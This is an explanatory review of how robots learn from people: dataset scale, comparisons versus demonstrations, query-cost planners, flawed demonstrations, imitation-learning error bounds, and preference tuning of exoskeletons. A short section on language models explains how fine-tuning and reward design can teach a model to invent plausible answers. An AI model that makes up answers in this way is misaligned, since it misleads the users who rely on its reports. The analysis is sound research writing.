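The largest robot datasets are now used to train vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Four reports from 2026 give the datasets' sizes: *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* and *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues). By contrast, *Phone2Act* (2026) describes a cheap system for controlling a robot arm with a smartphone.

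| What people taught | Data from people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task for a simulated robot | 700 comparisons, about 35 to 60 minutes | Christiano and colleagues |
| A backflip for a simulated robot | 900 comparisons, under an hour | Christiano and colleagues |
| One Atari game | 5,500 comparisons, about 5 hours | Christiano and colleagues |
| Putting a ball in a basket, with a pretrained model | 130 demonstrations, about an hour | *Phone2Act* |
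| Taking apart Lego | 338 hours of remote control | *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* |
| Folding towels | 400 hours of remote control | *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* |
| Many tasks on 9 kinds of robot | About 20,000 hours of robot data | *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* |
| Many tasks on 20 kinds of robot | About 90,000 hours of robot data, of which 50,000 were usable | Wu and colleagues |
| Many tasks in homes, shops, offices and factories | Over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers, plus over 7,200 hours on robots | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |

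At 2,000 working hours a year, 90,000 hours is 45 years of full-time work. The two kinds of data in the table did different jobs, so the table doesn't prove that comparisons take thousands of times less human time. A simulated robot learned from the comparisons which behaviour was better, then worked out the movements through long practice in simulation, which took no human time. The large datasets have to supply the movements themselves, for many tasks and many robots.

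More data still helps. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, success rates kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. But once a general model has been trained, teaching it a new task can take little data. *Phone2Act* started from a pretrained Nvidia model, and after its hour of demonstrations the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* learned four difficult tasks from an average of less than 10 hours of data each and succeeded 75% of the time.

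*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes remote control as slow, costly and limited by hardware, since every person who gives a demonstration needs a robot. Its developers collected most of their data with handheld grippers, which people can use without a robot. Each hour of gripper data is cheaper, but the developers also need some robot data to adapt the model from the gripper to a robot's body.

Recordings also have to be checked and labelled. Wu and colleagues threw away about 44% of their robot data. Software removed jerky recordings and ones in which almost nothing moved, and human annotators looked for blurred video and mismatches between the video and the robot's recorded position. People have traditionally also had to divide recordings into steps and describe each one. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a vision-language model labelled the 100,000 hours in about two weeks.

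Comparisons were cheap even in early work. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 answers for an Atari game would take 5 hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The estimate applies only if anyone can judge the behaviour, and the cost would be much higher if each answer required an hour of a surgeon's time.

### Bits per minute

The example of the four reward functions can show how much a learner gains per minute of a person's effort. Suppose a demonstration takes 2 minutes, and a comparison takes 30 seconds with short clips and 90 seconds with long ones. Suppose also that the person answers 90% of comparisons correctly with either clip length.

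| First piece of data | Time | Information gain | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, short clips | 30 seconds | 0.53 bits | 1.06 |
| Comparison, long clips | 90 seconds | 0.53 bits | 0.35 |
| Demonstration, 60% reliable | 2 minutes | 0.40 bits | 0.20 |
| Demonstration, 70% reliable | 2 minutes | 0.64 bits | 0.32 |
| Demonstration, 97% reliable | 2 minutes | 1.76 bits | 0.88 |

With short clips, comparisons provide the most bits per minute, whoever gives the demonstration. With long clips, demonstrations provide more than comparisons only if the demonstrator is more than about 72% reliable. For comparisons to provide more bits per minute than the most skilled demonstrator in the table, each must take less than about 36 seconds.

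But these rates apply only to the first answer. A second comparison about the route adds only 0.21 bits, and a third adds 0.12. The learner gains 1.06 bits from one minute of short comparisons, one about the route and one about the height. After two minutes and four comparisons, it has 1.48 bits, less than the 1.76 bits from one skilled demonstration in the same time. Even after three minutes and six comparisons, it has only 1.72 bits. Comparisons therefore provide information faster at first but take longer than a skilled demonstration to resolve the learner's uncertainty.

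Demonstrations also become less informative when repeated. Three demonstrations from a 70% reliable demonstrator take six minutes and together provide 1.33 bits, less than the 1.93 bits obtained by adding their separate gains. Four long comparisons take the same time and provide 1.48 bits.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed times. People using the smartphone controls in *Phone2Act* recorded two or three demonstrations a minute. At that speed, even the 70% reliable demonstrator would start at 1.3 to 1.9 bits per minute, ahead of the short comparisons. But people answered Christiano and colleagues' queries in 3 to 5 seconds each, which would give 6 to 11 bits per minute in this example. Timing a few people on both tasks is therefore a better way for a designer to choose between them than following a general rule.

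### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues have the learner stop asking questions once every remaining question costs more, in bits, than it is expected to reveal.

Suppose the designer decides that a short comparison is worth the person's time only if it should add at least 0.2 bits of information. The first question about the route should add 0.53 bits and the second 0.21, so the learner asks both. If the two answers agree, the learner assigns 99% probability to one preference and a third question would add only 0.03 bits, so it stops asking about the route. If they disagree, the learner is back at 50–50 and another question would again add 0.53 bits, so it asks again. This rule uses more of the person's time when the answers conflict, whereas asking a fixed number of questions would waste some of it.

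A learner can count some questions as more effort to answer than others. In one test, Bıyık and colleagues gave a question a smaller effort penalty if its two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because such a choice may be easier to interpret. They set the overall size of the penalties using 100 simulated users and tested the stopping rule on 100 others. In all four simulated tasks, the learner stopped asking when its total information minus the penalties was near its maximum. Participants in their user studies answered a fixed number of questions, so those studies don't show how well the rule works with people.

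The proof that stopping is optimal also has a gap. It assumes that a series of questions can't reveal more than the sum of what each would reveal alone. This holds for a series fixed in advance, but a learner can choose its second question after seeing the first answer. A first question that takes slightly more effort than its own information justifies may then still be worth asking, because the answer can show which question to ask next. The rule is a sensible default, but it may stop too early.

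### Letting the software choose the kind of question

The same trade-off can guide the choice between kinds of question. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, built a system that can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a thumbs up or down. For each new question, the software

1. generates a sample of random trajectories from the robot's current state
2. finds the most informative question of each kind, given its current beliefs about the reward weights
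3. divides each question's information gain by the logarithm of its cost
4. asks the question with the highest score and updates its beliefs.

When the researchers ignored costs, the system asked for one demonstration and then almost only comparisons in three of the four simulated tasks (a control problem, the lunar lander and placing toppings on a pizza). In the fourth, the system had to estimate eight numbers directly and couldn't ask for demonstrations, so it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. When the researchers assumed costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a thumbs up or down, the system asked for a thumbs up or down much more often.

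On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned better than systems that used only one kind of question or a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same state. A second demonstration from the same state is likely to look almost the same as the first, so INQUIRE did better by switching to another kind of question.

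Dividing by the logarithm of the cost reduces the effect of cost differences. A demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, but it has to be only 30% more informative to get the same score. The score also depends on the units. If the designer multiplied all the costs by 100, a demonstration would need to be only 10% more informative, even though the person's effort hadn't changed. Bıyık and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the cost instead, but they have to express it in bits.

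The tests also used an ideal teacher. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, explains that the simulated teacher always picked the better trajectory in a comparison, demonstrated the best one in a random sample, and gave a thumbs up to any behaviour in the top quarter. Real people make more mistakes with some kinds of question than with others, but INQUIRE used the same high rationality coefficient, β = 20, for all four kinds. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest setting a separate β for each kind. Otherwise, the software could keep asking someone who can't steer the robot for demonstrations.

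INQUIRE also treats learning the reward function as the goal, whereas someone working next to a robot mainly wants to get the job done. Sometimes it is cheaper for the person to do a task than to teach it. Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, present a planner called COIL that takes this into account. It receives a list of upcoming tasks, such as objects that will arrive on a conveyor belt, and tries to minimise the total cost of finishing them all. The main experiments assumed these costs:

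| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The robot does a task | 10 |
| The person says how they want a task done | 20 |
| The person does a task | 80 |
| The person teaches a skill by demonstration | 50, 100 or 200 |
| The robot fails at a task | 100 |
| The robot puts an object in the wrong place | 100 |

The person states a preference by choosing from all the available options, such as the bins an object could go into, rather than comparing two movements.

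Suppose n objects of the same kind will arrive. If the person teaches the robot with one demonstration and one stated preference, and the robot learns successfully, the total cost is the cost of the demonstration plus 20 + 10n. If the person handles every object, the total is 80n. With a demonstration cost of 50, the two options cost the same for one object. With a demonstration cost of 100, teaching costs less if there are at least two objects, and with a demonstration cost of 200, if there are at least four.

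COIL has to solve this problem for many kinds of object at once. Vats and colleagues treat it like a company's decision about where to open warehouses, a problem for which fast approximate methods already exist. Each demonstration, like a warehouse, has an upfront cost and can then serve all later tasks of a similar kind. COIL asks about a preference only if the expected saving from the answer exceeds the cost of asking, and it replans after every step.

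In a simple simulation where the robot could learn every skill, COIL and three alternatives had identical total costs when the cost of a demonstration was low. COIL's total was 6% below the best alternative's at the middle demonstration cost and 3% below at the highest, though the 3% difference wasn't statistically significant. In a simulated packing task with mugs too wide for the robot's gripper, COIL detected that teaching had failed and assigned the mugs to the person. Its total cost in that task was 11% to 17% below the best alternative's. One alternative chose actions by information gain minus a scaled cost. At the low and middle demonstration costs, it requested a demonstration for all 30 objects and never let the robot work alone.

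On a real conveyor belt, COIL's average cost was 870 points, 19% lower than its rival's 1,075. This result comes from only four runs of 20 objects, and a pretrained policy gave the demonstrations in place of a person. COIL's total was lower because it made fewer preference requests, 1.5 compared with 14, and each request added 20 points. The person handled more objects under COIL, about 12 compared with 10. If each request had added 5 points and both systems had behaved the same way, their totals would have been almost equal.

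The assumed costs therefore largely determine the result, and nobody measured them. Vats and colleagues cite Koppol and colleagues as evidence that demonstrations cost more than preference queries, but that study did not find this, and comparisons took longer on the lunar lander task. INQUIRE also assigns a demonstration twice the cost of a comparison, even for its own lunar lander task, although the paper presents these costs only as an example. In both methods the designer sets the costs, and can replace these guesses with measured times and effort ratings. COIL also needs the list of tasks in advance, which is more realistic in a factory than in a home.

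## When are demonstrations unreliable, and what can rescue them?

The cost comparisons assumed that a demonstration, once recorded, shows what the person wants. Often it doesn't, and the remedy depends on why.

### Poor control

*A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) compares the usual ways to teach an industrial robot arm. The simplest is to guide the arm by hand. This needs no extra equipment and comes naturally to most people, but the recordings are noisy and a large arm is tiring to move. The force readings are also unreliable, because the person is pushing on the arm while it touches things. Guiding by hand is therefore a poor way to teach a robot to press a peg into a tight hole.

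Remote control gives cleaner force readings because nobody touches the arm, but it requires sensors and a well-designed interface, and operators often need training. A common compromise is to teach the motion by hand and use remote control for the parts that involve contact. The interface can also let the operator adjust one thing at a time. In one system that Barekatain and colleagues describe, some joystick buttons change only the arm's speed and others only its position.

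The teacher can also demonstrate each part of the task separately. For the peg, the parts are the reach, the move, the insertion and what to do when the peg misses the hole. This takes more effort, but software has trouble finding conditional steps like "if it misses, try again" in one long recording.

In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) taught robot boats to play capture the flag from demonstrations in which people chose between prepared manoeuvres, such as "attack" or "defend", instead of steering. They found that learning a policy that reflected the person's strategy took less data this way than with demonstrations of low-level actions. Someone has to program the manoeuvres first, though, and no interface helps if nobody can perform the task.

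### The wrong standard

Even people who control the machine well can demonstrate behaviour they don't want from it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the car handled some of the same situations in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know one of the styles was theirs. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter in the steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

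The researchers used measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at intersections to score how defensive each style was. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. But when the four tasks were taken individually, the difference was significant in only two, and in one of the others the average preference was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

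In each task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style actually was. One student complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving. Asking people whether they want a car that drives like them could therefore get a misleading yes.

More demonstrations would only record the wrong style more precisely. A better remedy is to have people rate or compare different driving styles from the passenger seat. The study was small, the simulator didn't move, and a choice between four styles can't show exactly how defensively the students wanted the car to drive. But the study is direct evidence against the assumption, made in earlier work on learning driving styles, that people want a car to drive as they do.

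### Choices under risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) found systematic errors in how people handle risk. Thirty online participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping would get them fined for being late, while running a red light would cost them $500. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was cheaper on average, but most people chose to stop. When one option was much better than the other, they chose it 93% of the time, so they weren't answering carelessly.

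In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Ten people did the task in the laboratory after practising and being encouraged to earn as many points as possible. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

The noisily rational model can't produce this result if people want only points. At β = 0 it predicts an even split, and at any higher β it predicts that most people will choose the unstable tower. A learner that uses this model would have to infer that people want something else, such as to avoid seeing cups fall.

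Kwon and colleagues replaced the model with cumulative prospect theory, which comes from behavioural economics and describes how people distort rewards and probabilities. In its usual form, people underestimate differences between large rewards, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. The first distortion alone can explain the preference for the stable tower. If a reward of R points feels like √R, the stable tower feels worth 4.5 and the unstable one 0.2 × 10.2, or about 2.0.

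The new model predicted people's choices significantly better in both tasks. At the traffic light, the improvement came entirely from cases where people chose the option that was worse on average. In the laboratory, people finished their towers faster with a robot that used the new model, because the robot was less likely to reach for the cups they wanted.

This study is weaker evidence about demonstrations than about choices, because nobody was trying to teach the robot and the researchers supplied the rewards and probabilities. A learner that also had to infer the rewards would have trouble telling a general fear of risk from a dislike of collapsing towers. Giving up one expected point in 21 for certainty is also not a serious mistake. Having people compare finished towers may be a better way to find out what they value, since those choices involve no risk.

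### Divided attention

Earlier, someone carrying coffee concentrated on keeping the cup upright and let the distance to the laptop vary. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues try to detect such neglected features and ask about them. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model picks out the features that a typical person would consider necessary for the task.
2. Software measures how much each of these features varies across the first demonstrations.
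3. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the feature either did or didn't matter, and picks the most probable set of neglected features.
4. The robot names these features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. The learner fits one reward function to all the demonstrations, but with different rationality coefficients. For the laptop, β is low in the old demonstrations and high in the new ones. For the features that the person attended to at first, it is the other way round.

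In simulation, the software started with ten demonstrations in which the simulated person neglected one or two features, and requested up to five more. It recovered the reward function faster than a method that queried random features, and did nearly as well as one that was given the neglected features. The benefit was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that were otherwise good tended to be at a good height too.

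Twelve people then guided a real arm by hand under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed the path it would currently take. In the third, it named the neglected feature, either the distance to a person or the distance to the laptop. The researchers supplied the correct feature every time, so the study tested the explanations but not the detection of neglected features.

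After an explanation, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions they made it slightly worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. But most of the benefit came from the separate coefficients in the fifth step. Without them, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used separate coefficients, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Explanations therefore helped mainly by showing what the person was attending to, which could only have been guessed in the other conditions.

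Naming the feature was also ambiguous. When asked to focus on the distance to the laptop, some people kept the arm as far away as possible, while others showed how close it could safely get. A designer could reduce this ambiguity by also asking what distance the person wants, which wouldn't require another demonstration. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the workload either. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot's path, and two preferred neither.

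### How small copying errors compound

A policy cloned from good demonstrations can still perform badly. Suppose it lets the arm drift two centimetres towards the laptop. If no demonstration passed through that position, the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, which may take the arm even further from anything in the data. This difference between the situations a policy encounters and those it was trained on is called distribution shift.

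*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two bounds on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, the copy can lose up to 1 point at each step, and its average error rate is ε in the situations the expert visits.

Until its first mistake, the copy stays in those situations. The chance that the first mistake comes at a particular step is therefore no higher than the error rate at that step, and these rates add up to Tε over the whole run. After the mistake, the copy may be somewhere the expert never went, where it could lose a point at every remaining step. There are at most T of these, so

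expected extra cost ≤ Tε · T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is a loss of 100 points, which is the most the task allows. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about a copy that is right 99% of the time.

The second bound assumes that the error rate is ε in the situations the copy itself reaches, and that a single mistake loses at most u points if the expert takes over afterwards. The copy then loses at most uTε points more than the expert. If u is 1, the bound for the same task is 1 point instead of 100. If mistakes can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

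Most tasks fall somewhere in between, depending on how well the copy recovers:

| What happens after a mistake | Expected cost over 100 steps at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| The copy recovers at once | 1 point |
| Each mistake costs at most five points | At most 5 points |
| The copy stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 points |
| The copy never recovers, and the risk is 1% at every step | 37 points |
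| The copy never recovers, and always makes its mistake at the first step | 100 points |

The third row comes from a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite. In the last row, the error rate still averages 1% because the copy makes no further errors in the situations the expert visits.

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get the smaller bound. The first policy is an ordinary clone, which then controls the system, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies comes close to the linear bound. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

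DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* But it needs an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action without being in control. Training must also allow the early policies to make mistakes, which is acceptable in a game but not on a motorway.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The first bound seems to show that cloning is unsuited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the quadratic penalty disappears under four conditions:

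- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The set of policies that the learner can choose from includes the expert's.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as almost all modern systems do.
- Training minimises the log loss, which is log(1/p) when the learner gave the expert's action a probability of p.

With n demonstrations, the cloned policy then falls short of the expert by at most

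8R · log(2N/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. R is the highest total reward that a run can earn, and N is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the task matters only through R. If every step can earn a point, a task that is twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations to keep the loss below a given number of points. Under the older analysis, it would need four times as many. If a run earns a single point for success at the end, the length doesn't matter at all.

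The improvement comes from counting errors per run instead of per step. If the copy departs from the expert in 1% of runs, the average loss is at most 1 point out of 100, even if every departure ruins the whole run. If it instead makes independent errors at a rate of 1% per step, 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one. Foster and colleagues show that minimising the log loss limits the share of runs with a departure, and that the number of demonstrations this takes doesn't grow with the length of the task.

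Ross and colleagues' bounds still hold for a given error rate per step, but the advice to designers changes. Under the four conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better than cloning in general, although it may do better for particular kinds of policy.

These conditions are hard for a human expert to meet. People don't always take the same action, and someone might pass the laptop on the left one day and on the right the next. With such an expert, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, and halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If mistakes are easy to recover from, growth with length is linear. Growth is also quadratic when each step has a separate policy, and DAgger can help in that case.

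Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking body and an Atari game. As predicted, the loss as a share of the total reward didn't grow with the length of the task. But the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are more consistent than people. The researchers expect that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice and that consulting an expert sometimes helps, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture. It still makes sense to try the log loss and some more ordinary demonstrations before asking an expert to label thousands of the clone's mistakes.

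### Copying answers in language models

Language models meet two of the four conditions almost automatically, because the same parameters produce every word and training usually minimizes the log loss. In Foster and colleagues' simplified text generation experiments, the quality of the copy depended little on the length of the text, though the results were less clear-cut than for the control tasks.

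The condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy is harder to meet. Suppose a demonstrator looks up when a village church was built and writes "1874", a fact that wasn't in the model's earlier training data. Fine-tuning makes "1874" a more likely answer to this question. It doesn't help the model date other churches, but it does make the model more likely to answer such questions with an exact year. The demonstrator followed the rule "give the year if you have found it", but the training data contain only the question and the year. A model trained on many such answers can therefore learn to make up plausible ones.

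One remedy is to fit the demonstrations to the model. Developers first test which questions the model can answer, then have demonstrators write "I don't know" for the others. If demonstrators also wrote this for questions the model can answer, the model would learn to withhold correct answers.

Reinforcement learning is another remedy, because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c), so with c = 3 the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. But if wrong answers lose no points, guessing is always worthwhile, and reinforcement learning will encourage the same invented answers as careless copying of demonstrations.

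### Learning from demonstrations known to be flawed

Sometimes flawed demonstrations are all a designer can get. They can still be useful if the designer knows something about how good they are.

One method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), needs a ranking of the demonstrations. As Crowley and colleagues describe it, the learner uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model that gives the better run in each pair a higher total reward. It then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that scores higher still. Suppose three demonstrations pass 5, 10 and 15 centimetres from the laptop, and someone ranks the widest path best. A reward that rises with distance fits this ranking, so the trained policy might pass at 30 centimetres, which is better than any of the demonstrations. It might also pass at 80 centimetres and knock over the fruit bowl, because the ranking doesn't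 show where the benefit ends.

Ranking demonstrations by hand can take many hours. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) avoids this by cloning the demonstrator and making the clone act at random some of the time, at five levels from 1% to 100%. It assumes that more randomness means worse behaviour, and ranks the runs accordingly. This works if the demonstrator is better than random in every way that matters. But if the demonstrator always carries a cup over a laptop, random movements will sometimes take the cup elsewhere. The noisier runs are then safer for the laptop, yet D-REX ranks them lower.

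Crowley and colleagues report that D-REX substantially outperformed its demonstrators in Atari games and in tasks with simulated bodies, but that T-REX struggled with long games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Both methods can compare short clips, which in a long game may show different parts of the task. SPLASH compares whole runs and discards any pair in which the supposedly better run had a lower score or a worse result. It learned capture the flag significantly better than earlier methods, but the designer has to supply a way to score the runs.

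When several people give demonstrations, the learner can give more weight to the better ones. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods that make the learner follow an expert more closely when the expert seems more reliable. In the noisily rational model, this means giving each person their own β.

In the earlier example with four candidate reward functions, suppose two demonstrators who are 70% reliable carry the cup wide and high, and one who is 97% reliable carries it wide and low. A learner that treats all three as 70% reliable gives "wide and high" a probability of 84%. With the correct reliabilities, it instead gives "wide and low" a probability of 66%. To weight demonstrators this way, the designer needs to know their reliabilities or have enough data to estimate them. Weighting also can't help if the best demonstrators share a bias. Skilled drivers, for example, might all drive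 more aggressively than they would like to be driven.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the designer to state only how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible behaviour. It doesn't need a ranking or a model of people's errors. The learner rules out every reward function under which any demonstrator would fall short by more than the stated amount.

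Suppose the learner keeps a candidate reward function only if Ana and Ben both score within 0.1 of the best possible score. Under one candidate, the best is 0.90, Ana scores 0.85 and Ben scores 0.82, so the learner keeps it. Under another, the best is again 0.90, but Ana scores 0.88 and Ben only 0.60. The learner rejects this candidate because Ben's score is too low, even though Ana's is close to the best. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining candidates.

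This approach can combine people who are each good at a different part of a task. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Standard inverse reinforcement learning with the noisily rational model barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing.

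A small test with a language model gave similar results. Each of five simulated demonstrators called one of five arithmetic tools correctly and the others incorrectly. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score answers, then checked whether it preferred a correct answer to one with at most one mistake. It did 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance. These figures measure how well the model judges answers, and the researchers didn't train a model to write better ones.

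The method also works better when demonstrations are consistently biased. When the awkward joystick made every demonstration wide and high, the noisily rational learner assigned 99% probability to the wrong reward function. With a limit loose enough to allow for the extra height, "wide and low" would remain a candidate, but so would other reward functions, including one that gives everything the same reward. Kim and colleagues choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random.

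The designer therefore needs a bad policy for comparison and a realistic limit for each demonstrator. If the limit is too tight, the learner may reject the true reward function, and if it is too loose, the demonstrations rule out very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data.

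## What can be used when nobody can demonstrate the task?

A designer can often work around flawed demonstrations, but people can't demonstrate some tasks at all. What to do then depends on whether the obstacle is the machine, the danger of trying or a lack of human skill.

### What stops people from demonstrating

Often people can't demonstrate a task because of the machine's body or its controls. Nobody can make a robot walk by setting the torques of twelve motors, even though most people can walk. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that a demonstration may require a lot of expertise and can be difficult in complex systems. A better interface sometimes solves the problem, as the handheld grippers and the menu of prepared manoeuvres did, but no interface will let people use their own experience to show a one-legged robot how to hop.

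In other cases people could perform the task, but trying would be too dangerous. A skilled driver could show a car how to recover from a skid at motorway speed, but a failed attempt might kill someone. The driver may still be able to demonstrate the recovery in a simulator, so the designer should consider simulation before giving up on demonstrations.

Finally, the task may exceed human skill. For example, a company may have no one who can write a tune as good as the ones its employees admire. A better interface or a simulator won't help in this case, but a better demonstrator might, if one exists.

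Preference queries can help in all of these cases because the software produces the behaviour and the person only has to recognise which result is better. But a query is as dangerous as a demonstration if a car has to skid on a real road so that someone can compare two recoveries.

### The backflip

In the best-known example, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated robot consisting of a single jointed leg, to do a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement. They used the same method to train a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, with 800 comparisons, and a car in a racing game to stay level with other cars, with about 1,300, although changes in the background sometimes disrupted the car's behavior. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the results don't show how well untrained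 people would do.

Training could begin before any clip showed a complete backflip. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so some of its clips tip the leg further backwards than others. If the person picks those clips, the reward model gives backward rotation a higher score, the policy learns to rotate further, and the next clips show something closer to a flip. This works only if some early clips are better than others, because otherwise the person has no basis for choosing between them.

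Later work taught Hopper a double backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) needed 300 answers from people and a reward model that took the earlier part of the movement into account. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because the middle of the first rotation looks much like the middle of the second. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had the user compare groups of behaviours, so each decision produced several preferences, for a total of 1,032 in 34 minutes.

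### What a preference query needs

The simulated Hopper robot could fall thousands of times without hurting anyone. When the candidates are physical, the designer has to make them safe first, usually by limiting the search to a range that experts consider acceptable. The search will then miss the best setting if it lies outside that range.

The candidates must also differ noticeably. Asking whether someone prefers merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, for example, reveals almost nothing. Wilde and colleagues point out that people's answers may become noisier when they are indifferent. *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* spreads the candidates further apart for this reason.

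Finally, the person who answers must be able to perceive the difference that matters. Anyone can see whether Hopper has turned over, but only the wearer can feel whether a leg brace is comfortable, so the question should go to the wearer rather than to an engineer who is watching. Some differences also take time to appear, and if the question comes too early, the answer won't reflect them.

### Exoskeletons and artificial knees

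Preference queries suit wearable robots because users can feel the result of the settings but can't specify them. For example, someone can tell that a step feels wrong without knowing how stiff the device's knee joint should be.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that moves the wearer's legs. They began by varying only step length, with 15 options spaced so that people could tell neighbouring ones apart. They also measured the wearer's energy use, which engineers often tune exoskeletons to reduce, but it did not indicate which gaits people preferred, because the exoskeleton moved their legs for them.

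Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended the search to six settings: the length, duration, width and height of each step, and two angles of the pelvis. With ten values for each setting there are a million combinations, too many for the software to keep an estimate of each while someone waits. It therefore searches along one line at a time:

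1. The software estimates how much the wearer likes the gaits tried so far, assuming that similar gaits feel similar.
2. It draws a line in a random direction through the current favourite, and considers only the gaits on that line and those already tried.
3. It draws at random one set of scores that is plausible given the answers, and picks the gait with the highest score. A gait that nobody has tried will sometimes come out on top, which keeps the search from settling too early.
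4. The wearer walks with this gait, says whether it is better than the previous one, and can suggest a change such as shorter steps.

All the gaits came from a library that the researchers had computed in advance, and the wearers decided when to start and stop walking.

Two studies apply similar methods to other devices. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned the push that a hip exoskeleton gives at each point in the step. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026) tuned a powered artificial knee with two versions of their method, one limited to five values per setting and one that allowed any value.

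| Study | Settings | Comparisons per person | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | Step length | At most 19 | 3 able-bodied | Blind rankings of three gaits matched the software's ranking for all 3 |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | At most 29 | 6 able-bodied | Tuned gait won 20 of 24 comparisons with random ones |
| Taddei and colleagues, five values | 4 | 5, then about 10 per run | 2 able-bodied, 1 amputee | Tuned setting won 93% |
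| Taddei and colleagues, any value | 4 | 15, then about 35 per run | 1 amputee | Tuned setting won 67% |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 20 per run | 5 able-bodied | Tuned setting won 91% |

In Taddei and colleagues' study, a run of questions took participants about 9 minutes when each setting had five possible values. When settings could take any value, a run took about 14 minutes, plus about 7 minutes of initial questions. Tuning four settings by hand took 46 to 92 minutes in an earlier study that Taddei and colleagues cite.

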